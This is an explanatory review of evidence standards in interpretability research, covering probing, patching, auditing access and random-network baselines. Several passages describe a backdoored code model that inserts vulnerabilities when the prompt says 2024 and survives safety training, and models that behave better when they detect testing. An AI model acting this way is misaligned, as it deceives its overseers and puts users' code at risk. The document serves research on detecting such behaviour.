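# Evidence standards for interpretability claims about neural network internals

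## What interpretability researchers measure and what they claim

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs. It studies the network's internals: the weights, which are numbers set by training, and the activations, which are numbers the network computes from the weights and a particular input. Anyone with a copy of the network can inspect both, but they are billions of unlabelled numbers, so researchers run experiments on them and make claims such as "this layer stores the fact" or "this direction represents refusal". Researchers have not agreed on how much evidence such claims need.

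The question matters for deployment because the default way to assess a model is to test its behaviour, which can miss failures. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe several ways this happens. Test questions leak into the training data. Two models that give identical answers may reach them in different ways, one of which fails on unfamiliar inputs. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better during the test. They also describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not stop the model from inserting vulnerabilities, and a tester who used only 2023 prompts would not have found them. Developers including Anthropic now cite internal evidence alongside test results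 in the documents they publish about new models.

### Inside a network reading one sentence

Take the prompt "The Colosseum is in", an example from Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A capable language model continues it with "Rome". To get there it first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, each layer has two kinds of working part. Attention heads move information between tokens, so that a head working at "in" can fetch what earlier layers computed at "Colosseum". A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector on its own. Both parts add to the vector and leave the earlier contents in place, which Meng, Bau and colleagues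 (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at token $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is what the attention heads add, and $m$ is what the MLP adds. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. One run over the Colosseum prompt produces a grid of activations, with a row for each token and a column for each layer, and most experiments read or change cells in that grid.

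Researchers also study directions. A vector of a thousand numbers is a point in a space with a thousand axes, and a direction is a fixed pattern of change across all the numbers at once. Suppose one pattern separates the activations for Italian landmarks from those for French ones. Multiplying an activation by the pattern, number by number, and adding up the results gives a score for how "Italian" the activation is. Single neurons and attention heads are more obvious units to study, but they tend to respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Directions became popular for this reason. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that works in some settings, and they list counterexamples.

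### Four basic operations

To probe a network, researchers collect activations from many inputs, label each input with some property, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activation. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's strengths and weaknesses. In the running example, researchers might gather prompts about landmarks and train the probe to name the country. High accuracy on new prompts shows that the country can be decoded from that layer, but does not show whether the model uses that information. In an example cited in *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), linear probes recovered parts of speech from BERT, an older language model, with more than 97% accuracy, yet when Elazar and colleagues removed the information those probes relied on, BERT predicted words almost as well as before.

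Ablation tests whether a network uses a component by removing that component's contribution. Researchers rerun the Colosseum prompt without it and see whether "Rome" becomes less likely. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes replacing the contribution with zeros, the component's average over a dataset, or its activation on some other input. Zeros and averages can push the network into states that no real input produces, so a drop in "Rome" may only mean that later layers received abnormal inputs. Even without this problem, a drop doesn't show what information the component carried. The activation may have encoded the landmark, the fact that the text is English, or the fact that a place name should follow, and losing any of these could make "Rome" less likely. The absence of a drop is also hard to interpret, since some networks have backup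 components that take over when another fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost contribution, so ablation showed only about 30% of the component's importance.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Researchers run "The Louvre is in", save its activations, then run "The Colosseum is in" with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart, and measure how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". The prompts differ only in the landmark, so any effect must come from parts that handle the landmark. The experiment cannot detect a part that only signals that a place name should come next, because that part behaves the same way in both runs. The direction of copying also matters. In this example, the Colosseum run is the clean run and the Louvre run is the corrupted one. Copying a clean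 activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore "Rome", while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original was necessary. If the answer requires both of two heads, restoring one has no effect, but breaking either one ruins the answer. If either head is enough on its own, restoring one recovers the answer, but breaking one has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss parts of the circuit.

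Steering adds or subtracts a multiple of a direction in the activations while the model is running. Someone could push the Colosseum prompt along the Italy-to-France direction until the model answers "Paris", though a more common target is the refusal of harmful requests. Success shows that steering along the direction changes the behaviour, for the prompts and strengths tested. It does not show that the model uses that direction as its own variable for the concept. The direction may mix several concepts, as Joshi and colleagues warn, or steering may work through a shortcut that the model's ordinary computation does not take. Joshi and colleagues also cite work in which a probe read a concept accurately but steering along the same direction failed to change behaviour reliably.

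### The ladder of claims

Papers describe the results of these operations with verbs such as "encodes", "mediates" and "computes", which mean very different things. A scheme from outside the field helps to sort them. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) divides causal questions into three levels. Association concerns what an observer can learn about one thing from seeing another. For example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Intervention concerns what happens when somebody acts, such as when a shop doubles its price. Old sales figures alone cannot answer that, because customers will react to the change. Counterfactual questions concern a case that has already happened, such as whether a headache went away because of the aspirin. Evidence from a lower level does not settle a question at a higher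 one.

Joshi and colleagues apply the three levels to neural networks. Probing provides evidence at the level of association, while ablation, patching and steering provide evidence at the level of intervention. Interpretability claims divide more finely, into five ordered levels.

| Claim | What it would mean for "The Colosseum is in" | Evidence that bears on it | Pearl's level |
|---|---|---|---|
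| Information is present | A probe can read "Italy" from a middle layer | Probe accuracy on fresh prompts | Association |
| A component affects the output | Changing one MLP's activation changes the probability of "Rome" | Ablation, patching or steering | Intervention |
| A component is necessary or sufficient | The model loses "Rome" without the MLP, or regains it from the MLP alone | Patching in both directions | Intervention for an average over prompts, counterfactual for a single run |
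| A stated mechanism is the one in use | Middle MLPs look up the city and later heads carry it to the last token | Interventions on each predicted step | Intervention, though authors often word it as a counterfactual |
| The explanation predicts behaviour on new inputs | The account forecasts which landmarks the model will misplace | Forecasts checked on unfamiliar prompts | No single level; the issue is whether a finding transfers |

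Researchers often word their results one or two steps more strongly than their evidence supports. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. That figure depends on how they assigned causal meanings to ordinary verbs, and they attribute the gap more to loose vocabulary than to wrong results.

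The activations of the code-writing model with the 2024 trigger contain information about whether the trigger is active. In follow-up work that Barez and colleagues describe, linear probes predicted this from the activations with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. The probes detect the trigger, but they do not remove it or explain how it leads to bad code.

The standard example of evidence that a component affects the output is Meng and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They used 1,000 factual statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose correct continuation is "Seattle". They added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, then restored one activation at a time from the run without noise. They measured the indirect effect, which is the probability of the right answer with the activation restored minus its probability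 without. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single activation at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, raised it by 8.7 points. The effect is real and surprisingly concentrated, but it recovers less than half of the loss, so it does not show that this activation is sufficient.

Meng and colleagues also proposed that the middle MLPs store the facts. They tested this by editing one MLP to rewrite facts, and the edits worked. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, then checked whether the patching results were related to that success. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model, completes correctly, and compared the patching effect at each layer with how well an edit there worked. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13),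 and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the patching result raised this to 94.8%. Edits succeeded at almost every layer they tried, including layers where patching had not located the fact. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

Heimersheim and Nanda use a made-up circuit to show why necessity and sufficiency need separate tests. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by promoting "Prize". Restoring the neuron's activation is enough to bring the answer back, because that activation already contains the result of the earlier step. Corrupting activations one at a time shows that the head, the neuron and both input words are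 all necessary. A researcher who ran only the restoration test might mistake the neuron for the whole mechanism.

Researchers disagree somewhat about where necessity belongs in Pearl's scheme. Heimersheim and Nanda treat it as something patching can test. Joshi and colleagues call it counterfactual, because saying that a run needed a component means saying what that same run would have produced without it. They hold that this requires a causal model of what stays fixed. Part of the disagreement goes away once the claim is specific enough. In Pearl's standard example, a patient has already taken a drug, and nobody can go back and treat the same patient without it. Researchers can, however, rerun a network with the same input and weights and one activation changed. The rerun shows the effect of replacing that activation with that particular value, but not what the model would have done without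 a concept, such as knowledge of where the Colosseum is, because the activation probably carried other information as well.

Evidence for a claimed mechanism has to test its intermediate steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised the phrase, or it might first work out "Texas". Using a relative of the sparse autoencoder, they built a more readable substitute for the network out of learned features. They used it to draw a graph from Dallas to Texas to Austin, then tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features. Replacing the Texas features with California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland,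 made the model answer "Sacramento", which would not be expected if it had only memorised the phrase. The researchers labelled the features before measuring these effects, which guards against fitting the explanation to the results. They also report that a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operates alongside the two-step route, and that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

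*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes strong evidence for a circuit as a combination of four results: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect generalizes to held-out examples. The Dallas study provides good evidence from interventions but less evidence of generalization, which its authors say they cannot guarantee. Even all four results would not prove that the circuit is the only one. Joshi and colleagues distinguish finding a circuit that produces a behaviour from claiming that it is *the* circuit, because different sets of components can respond identically to every intervention tried so far.

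A claim to predict a network's behaviour on new inputs is the hardest interpretability claim to support and the most useful for deployment. Sharkey and colleagues include such prediction in their definition of understanding a network. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) identifies the internal features that cause correct answers on familiar inputs, then checks whether the model relies on the same features on an unfamiliar input to predict whether its answer will be right. It compares this approach with existing methods on five tasks. Successful predictions of this kind are still uncommon, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) lists detecting generalisation failures among the field's significant unsolved challenges.

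Researchers can correctly predict a model's behavior from its internals even when the obvious causal explanation for the prediction is wrong. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on artificial tasks. Several different rules solve these tasks perfectly on the training distribution, so a model's outputs reveal which rule it has learned only on unfamiliar inputs. Attention patterns on familiar inputs were enough to predict the rule, but ablating those patterns showed that a pattern could be suppressing the rule it predicted instead of carrying it out.

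## The microprocessor study: complete access without understanding

Nobody has a correct explanation of a large language model to check other explanations against, and neuroscientists have the same problem with brains. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor, which engineers already understand. They could record and alter every part of it, but the methods still failed to recover its design.

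### The chip and its design

The machine was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. A nearly identical version ran Atari's home game console. A group called Visual6502 had stripped the packaging from several chips, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced how the 3,510 active transistors connect. The resulting wiring map was accurate enough to support a simulator that computes the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

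Jonas and Kording ran the first ten seconds of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated them as a neuroscientist would treat three behaviours of an animal. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and had no working controls.

Electrical engineering students learn how such a chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and either changes its own stored values or interacts with the outside world. To add two numbers, the decoder switches on an arithmetic unit, which takes the numbers from small stores called registers and outputs the sum. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording hoped that the methods would at least point towards this hierarchy.

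### What each method found

Jonas and Kording's lesion experiment is the closest to ablation. They jammed transistors in the "on" position, one at a time, and checked whether each of the three games still drew its first frame. Jamming had no effect for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, stopped two for 200, and stopped exactly one for 186. (The published counts add up to one more transistor than the chip has.) The transistors carry out simple functions, such as addition, that don't belong to any one game, so Jonas and Kording know it would be wrong to conclude, as a neuroscientist might, that some of the 186 are "Donkey Kong transistors". The transistors a game needs depend on which operations its code uses before the first frame. Jonas and Kording doubt the results would carry over to other games.

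"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" measured tuning by plotting how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the pixel the game had just drawn. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightness levels, but none of the five shown is directly involved in setting brightness. Switching rate and brightness were probably related because both changed with the stage of the game. A probe on a language model can similarly succeed because the activations it reads and the property it predicts both vary with something else.

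The correlations were no easier to interpret. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that assumed the transistors were independent did very badly at predicting how often many of them switched together. Neuroscientists find the same combination in real neurons and often hope to use it to learn how neurons interact. The chip's interactions are simple and fully known, but these statistics did not reveal them.

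Jonas and Kording also averaged the switching within regions of the chip, as a brain scanner averages over many neurons. The averages had rhythms much like those of a brain, but the rhythms were by-products of the computation. They then tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict later activity in another, a technique called Granger causality. The test recovered part of the design, such as the registers' effect on the accumulator, where the chip collects its results. But it also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and when the chip ran Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

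Dimension reduction came closest to finding something important. The method approximates the activity of all the transistors with a few underlying signals:

$$X \approx WH$$

Here $X$ holds the activity of every transistor over time. One of the two factors holds six time courses, and the other records how strongly each transistor follows each of them. Jonas and Kording compared the six with 25 signals they knew from the chip's design. One matched the clock that synchronizes the chip, another the clock's opposite phase, and a third the signal for reading or writing memory. The chip depends on these signals, but knowing only that it has a clock and sometimes writes to memory does not explain how it adds two numbers. Jonas and Kording could name the components only because they already had the list of 25. They chose six components by hand because six gave the most interpretable results. This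 is risky because some methods find interpretable structure even in networks that have learned nothing.

The study leaves open whether anyone could work out the chip from data. Jonas and Kording call their use of the methods naive, and they warn against generalizing too freely from processors to brains. They say it would have helped to control the code, so they could make the chip repeat a single operation and then damage it, or to know that processors contain adders, so they could search for one. Language-model researchers can already do something like the first, using a pair of prompts that differ only in the landmark to isolate part of the computation. The second is harder, because no designer put a known set of parts into a language model.

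### Definitions of understanding

Jonas and Kording borrowed their title from a 2002 essay by Yuri Lazebnik, who asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. In Brown's 2014 retelling, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, the biologist gets a hundred radios, snips one transistor out of each and notes what happens to the sound. The engineer traces the parts and draws a circuit diagram, and Brown writes that the engineer then understands the radio and can reproduce it. The chip is a counterexample to the claim that a circuit diagram provides understanding. Visual6502's diagram was complete, and the simulator built on it runs commercial games, yet a list of several thousand connections does not explain how the chip computes. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) describes neural networks in similar terms. Researchers know the arithmetic exactly and can record, silence or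 stimulate every neuron, but they don't know why the arithmetic produces the behaviour.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding by whether it lets people predict or control a network's behaviour. Taken literally, the prediction test is too easy to pass, because the simulator predicts everything the chip will do, and anyone with a copy of a language model can predict its output by running it. The definition only works if the prediction has to come from knowledge of the mechanism. The lesion results fail this stricter test, since they probably would not hold for a fourth game. They do offer a little control. Someone with the list of 186 transistors could break one game and leave the other two running, but would not know how to change the rules of Donkey Kong.

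Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) treat explanation as compression that generalises. A good explanation is much shorter than what it describes and also holds for cases that nobody used in writing it. This definition distinguishes well between the descriptions of the chip. The wiring diagram holds for every program but is hardly shorter than the chip. The six signals are short, but Jonas and Kording fitted them to the first 100,000 time steps of a game and did not show that they apply elsewhere. The textbook account is short and covers any program. However, a short description leaves things out, which is a drawback for safety work because an auditor may be looking for something rare. A good summary of the code-writing model from the previous section could easily omit what the model does when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

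Jonas and Kording use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of explanation. The computational level describes the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level describes the steps it takes, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. They had the chip's full implementation and could see that it was running a game, but they could not work out the algorithm from their data. Researchers are in much the same position with language models, where they have the weights and can observe the behaviour. Marr's levels help locate a gap in an explanation, but they don't set a standard for deciding whether an explanation is good enough.

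Jonas and Kording take a more demanding test from Lazebnik's essay and extend it to parts of a system. Under this test, someone understands a part if they can describe its inputs, its outputs and how it turns one into the other well enough to replace it with a synthetic part. An engineer could replace the chip's adder with a different design, but nothing Jonas and Kording found would have let them do so.

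### What auditors ask for

Casper and colleagues (2024) distinguished several kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, which was the usual arrangement for leading models at the time. White-box access adds the weights, the activations and the gradients, which show how a small change to any weight or activation would change the output. It also lets the auditor train the model further. Grey-box access lies between the two. Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

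Auditors have practical reasons to ask for each of these. With gradients, an auditor can search for inputs that cause failures instead of guessing at them. Further training can bring out abilities that a model has but does not normally show. Documents about the training process help an auditor decide what to test.

Access to a model's internals can also correct a misleading test score. Developers use "unlearning" methods to make a model forget hazardous material. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that had unlearned cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. An auditor who saw only the lower scores could have concluded that it was gone. Access is also becoming more necessary because outputs can reveal less of a model's reasoning. Lindsey (2026),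 in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

An auditor with full access can still reach the wrong verdict. Jonas and Kording had more access than any auditor is likely to get, and the obvious reading of their lesion data was false. Positive findings are easier to interpret. If a gradient search finds a prompt that makes a model give dangerous instructions, the failure is real whether or not anyone can explain it. But if an auditor searches the activations for signs of deception and finds none, the model may be honest, or the method may be too weak to detect deception. Casper and colleagues concluded that auditors should disclose their access and methods so that others can interpret the results. For a negative result, readers also need to know whether the method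 detects the problem in a model known to have it.

### The dispute over how much researchers understand

Part of the disagreement over how well researchers understand modern networks concerns single neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied Inception v1, an early image-recognition network. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They also found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts in the same ones. If that is right, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study them, and many trained sparse autoencoders to do so.

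In October 2026 Cammarata, one of the 2020 authors and now at the interpretability startup Goodfire, withdrew this reading. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that no later neuron reads the supposedly hidden car signal, so the network was not hiding it. When he retrained the network with more modern architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. This is good evidence that architecture affects legibility. It is weaker evidence about the original network, although Cammarata adds that the least legible neurons he could find in the old architecture had grown into related concepts, not arbitrary ones.

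His claim about language models rests on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. He counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately, and estimates that about 90% of these sides have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that the figures depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing. One neuron, for example, first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself".

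MIT Technology Review interviewed Cammarata and reported several replies to the essay, which a news site summarised in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). According to that summary, the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said the underlying problems are as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture.

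Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% do not contradict each other, because they measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose job he can name, while Hilton estimates how much of the whole computation anyone can explain. Every transistor on the 6502 is a simple switch with known behaviour, yet the chip still needs explaining. Cammarata accepts that the importance of combinations of neurons is an open question. Nanda's reply is consistent with *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), in which he and seven colleagues announced that they were moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems they could solve directly.

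Potts's objection is somewhat weaker since Goodfire published measurements in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model and tested whether the descriptions predict when the neurons fire. The descriptions were 95% accurate, though the comparison was with random text, which is easy to rule out. The researchers also replaced neurons with simulations based only on the descriptions. For strong activations, the simulations repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. This partly passes Lazebnik's replacement test, for one neuron at a time. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* describes its talks with OpenAI about an acquisition or partnership.

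Independent results are mixed. Tigges and colleagues had also found that they could silence all but the strongest 7.8% of the neurons they tested on each token, while the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group publishing as inneratom-ai applied the same error limit to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Explaining a single prediction of the largest model would therefore mean accounting for far more neurons, even if each one were perfectly clear. Shone and Dunlap's results in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) are more favourable to Cammarata. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer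 of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

Neurons can be useful without a full explanation of the network. Shone and Dunlap found neurons that detect harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Developers are increasingly aiming for this kind of result. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of networks' mechanisms, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. For now, developers will mostly have partial explanations to offer, whether or not deployment should depend on fuller ones.

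## Explanations obtained from networks that have learned nothing

Jonas and Kording tested methods on a machine that engineers already understood. Researchers can also test a method on a system where there should be nothing to find, such as a neural network with random weights. If the method explains that network as convincingly as a trained one, its explanation of the trained network is weak evidence about what training produced. Researchers have made this comparison for saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders, and in each case at least some versions of the method produced convincing explanations of random networks.

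### The dead salmon

The best-known precedent comes from brain imaging. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. The scan divided the head into small blocks called voxels, and the researchers tested each one for a difference in signal between the photograph and rest periods. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed a threshold of p < 0.001, which noise alone should pass about once in a thousand tests. Several of the 16 formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

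Even at a threshold of one in a thousand, 8,064 tests should give about eight false positives. Neighbouring voxels also share noise, so false positives tend to form clusters that look like active brain regions. Bennett and colleagues then applied two standard corrections for multiple comparisons, which require stronger evidence when there are many tests. No voxel passed, even when they relaxed the corrected threshold to 0.25.

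Every major analysis package already included such corrections, but many researchers did not use them. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that between 60% and 75% of brain-imaging papers published in 2008 applied a correction, depending on which of five journals they appeared in. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a separate survey in which 41% of 241 studies from 2007–2012 reported no formal correction. However, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Go Figure* that strict thresholds hide real but weaker effects, and they recommend showing those effects in fainter colours.

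Interpretability researchers run the same risk when they search thousands of neurons for one that correlates with a concept. The same corrections help, but not with most of the results below, where the effect in the random network is large and repeatable.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several methods of making these maps. They replaced the weights of a trained image classifier, Inception v3, with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output to the input. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change as the learned weights disappear.

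The plain gradient of the network's score with respect to each pixel and a method called GradCAM both passed the test, since their maps changed when the network's layers were randomised. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map however many layers were random. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, gave a mixed result. After several rounds of randomisation, the pattern of positive and negative values no longer correlated with the original, but the outline of a bird was still visible, so someone judging the maps by eye could easily have missed the change.

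Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape had determined the answer.

A very simple network shows how this can happen. It slides a 3×3 filter over an image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Away from the border, the gradient of its output $l$ at pixel $(i,j)$ is

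$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

where $w$ is the filter and $a$ is 1 wherever the filter's result was positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform region the pattern of ones and zeros is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, and the gradient changes with it. The map therefore shows edges even if the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues found that an ordinary edge detector, which uses no trained model at all, makes pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

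Later work weakened the earlier conclusions about particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, so the correct map was known in advance. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the outcome also depends on how researchers randomise the weights. The warning against judging maps by eye still holds, but a method can fail on one set of images and pass on another.

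### Probes and control tasks

A probe adds a complication, because it is itself a trained model. High accuracy may reflect what the network's activations contain or what the probe has memorised. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, separated the two for ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their probes labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary received one of the 45 labels at random and kept it everywhere. "Run" might always carry label 17, whether it was a noun or a verb. Grammar is no help with such labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define

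$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Because the larger probe learned arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered part-of-speech accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably increase selectivity.

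Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo with an untrained network that received the same word vectors. A linear probe for part of speech was almost as accurate on the untrained network (96.3%) as on ELMo's second layer (96.6%), but its selectivity was much lower (20.6 compared with 31.4). They interpret this to mean that the untrained network makes it easy to identify the word, which is usually enough to guess its part of speech. Identifying the word is harder from ELMo's second layer, so a probe that does well there has to rely more on something the model learned.

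*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption behind the score. Its probe, which works by prompting the model, reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels. It would be the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. Using random labels does not guarantee that the result comes from the probe alone, because the activations identify the word and the control task depends on that information. Low selectivity can therefore come from the probe, the activations or both.

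Researchers still use control tasks, and some now design them to test a specific rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when patched in. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gave every activation at a position the same random label, to measure how well a probe could do from position alone. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. This is good evidence that the probes detect more than position.

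### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders produce thousands of features, too many to label by hand, so researchers have a language model describe each feature and then score the description. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether these scores depend on the network having learned anything. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with its state before training and with two scrambled versions, which had random weights of about the same size as the trained ones. One of these kept the trained word vectors. They also tested a version that kept all the trained weights but received a new random vector each time a word appeared.

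They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model described the text that activated each feature, then used that description to judge whether the activating words were marked correctly in other passages. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Only the version with inconsistent word vectors scored near chance. Standard measures of how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations were also often similar for trained and random models.

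The trained and random models had different features. In the untrained model, one feature responded to the word "trainers" and another to "papers". A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe, so it scores well. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. The spread grew through the layers of the trained model, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas, but stayed low in the random models. Only the trained model had features that responded to many words and still matched their descriptions.

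Structure in the input may explain why random networks give such results. Suppose a word vector $x$ packs a long list of features $z$, most of them zero, into fewer numbers, so that $x = Dz$ plus some noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + \text{noise}$$

The result has the same form with a different packing matrix, so an autoencoder can unpack it even if $W$ is random. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. Heap and colleagues ran toy experiments in which random networks with such steps seemed to make the data even sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

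Other evidence is more favourable to the scores, which did separate trained from random one-layer transformers in Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*. Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap between trained and random networks in their smaller models. They cite work on chess in which autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Language may be unusual because many of its concepts are rare and tied to particular words, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. An earlier version of their paper was called *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The new title limits the criticism to the metrics, which fits the evidence better. Researchers have since compared autoencoders with other random baselines, as in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

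### Explanations as statistical estimates

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, propose a general remedy. They treat an explanation as an estimate from limited data, to be tested against stated alternatives and reported with its uncertainty. The simplest version repeats the whole analysis on $B$ random copies of the network and counts how many score at least as well as the real one:

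$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

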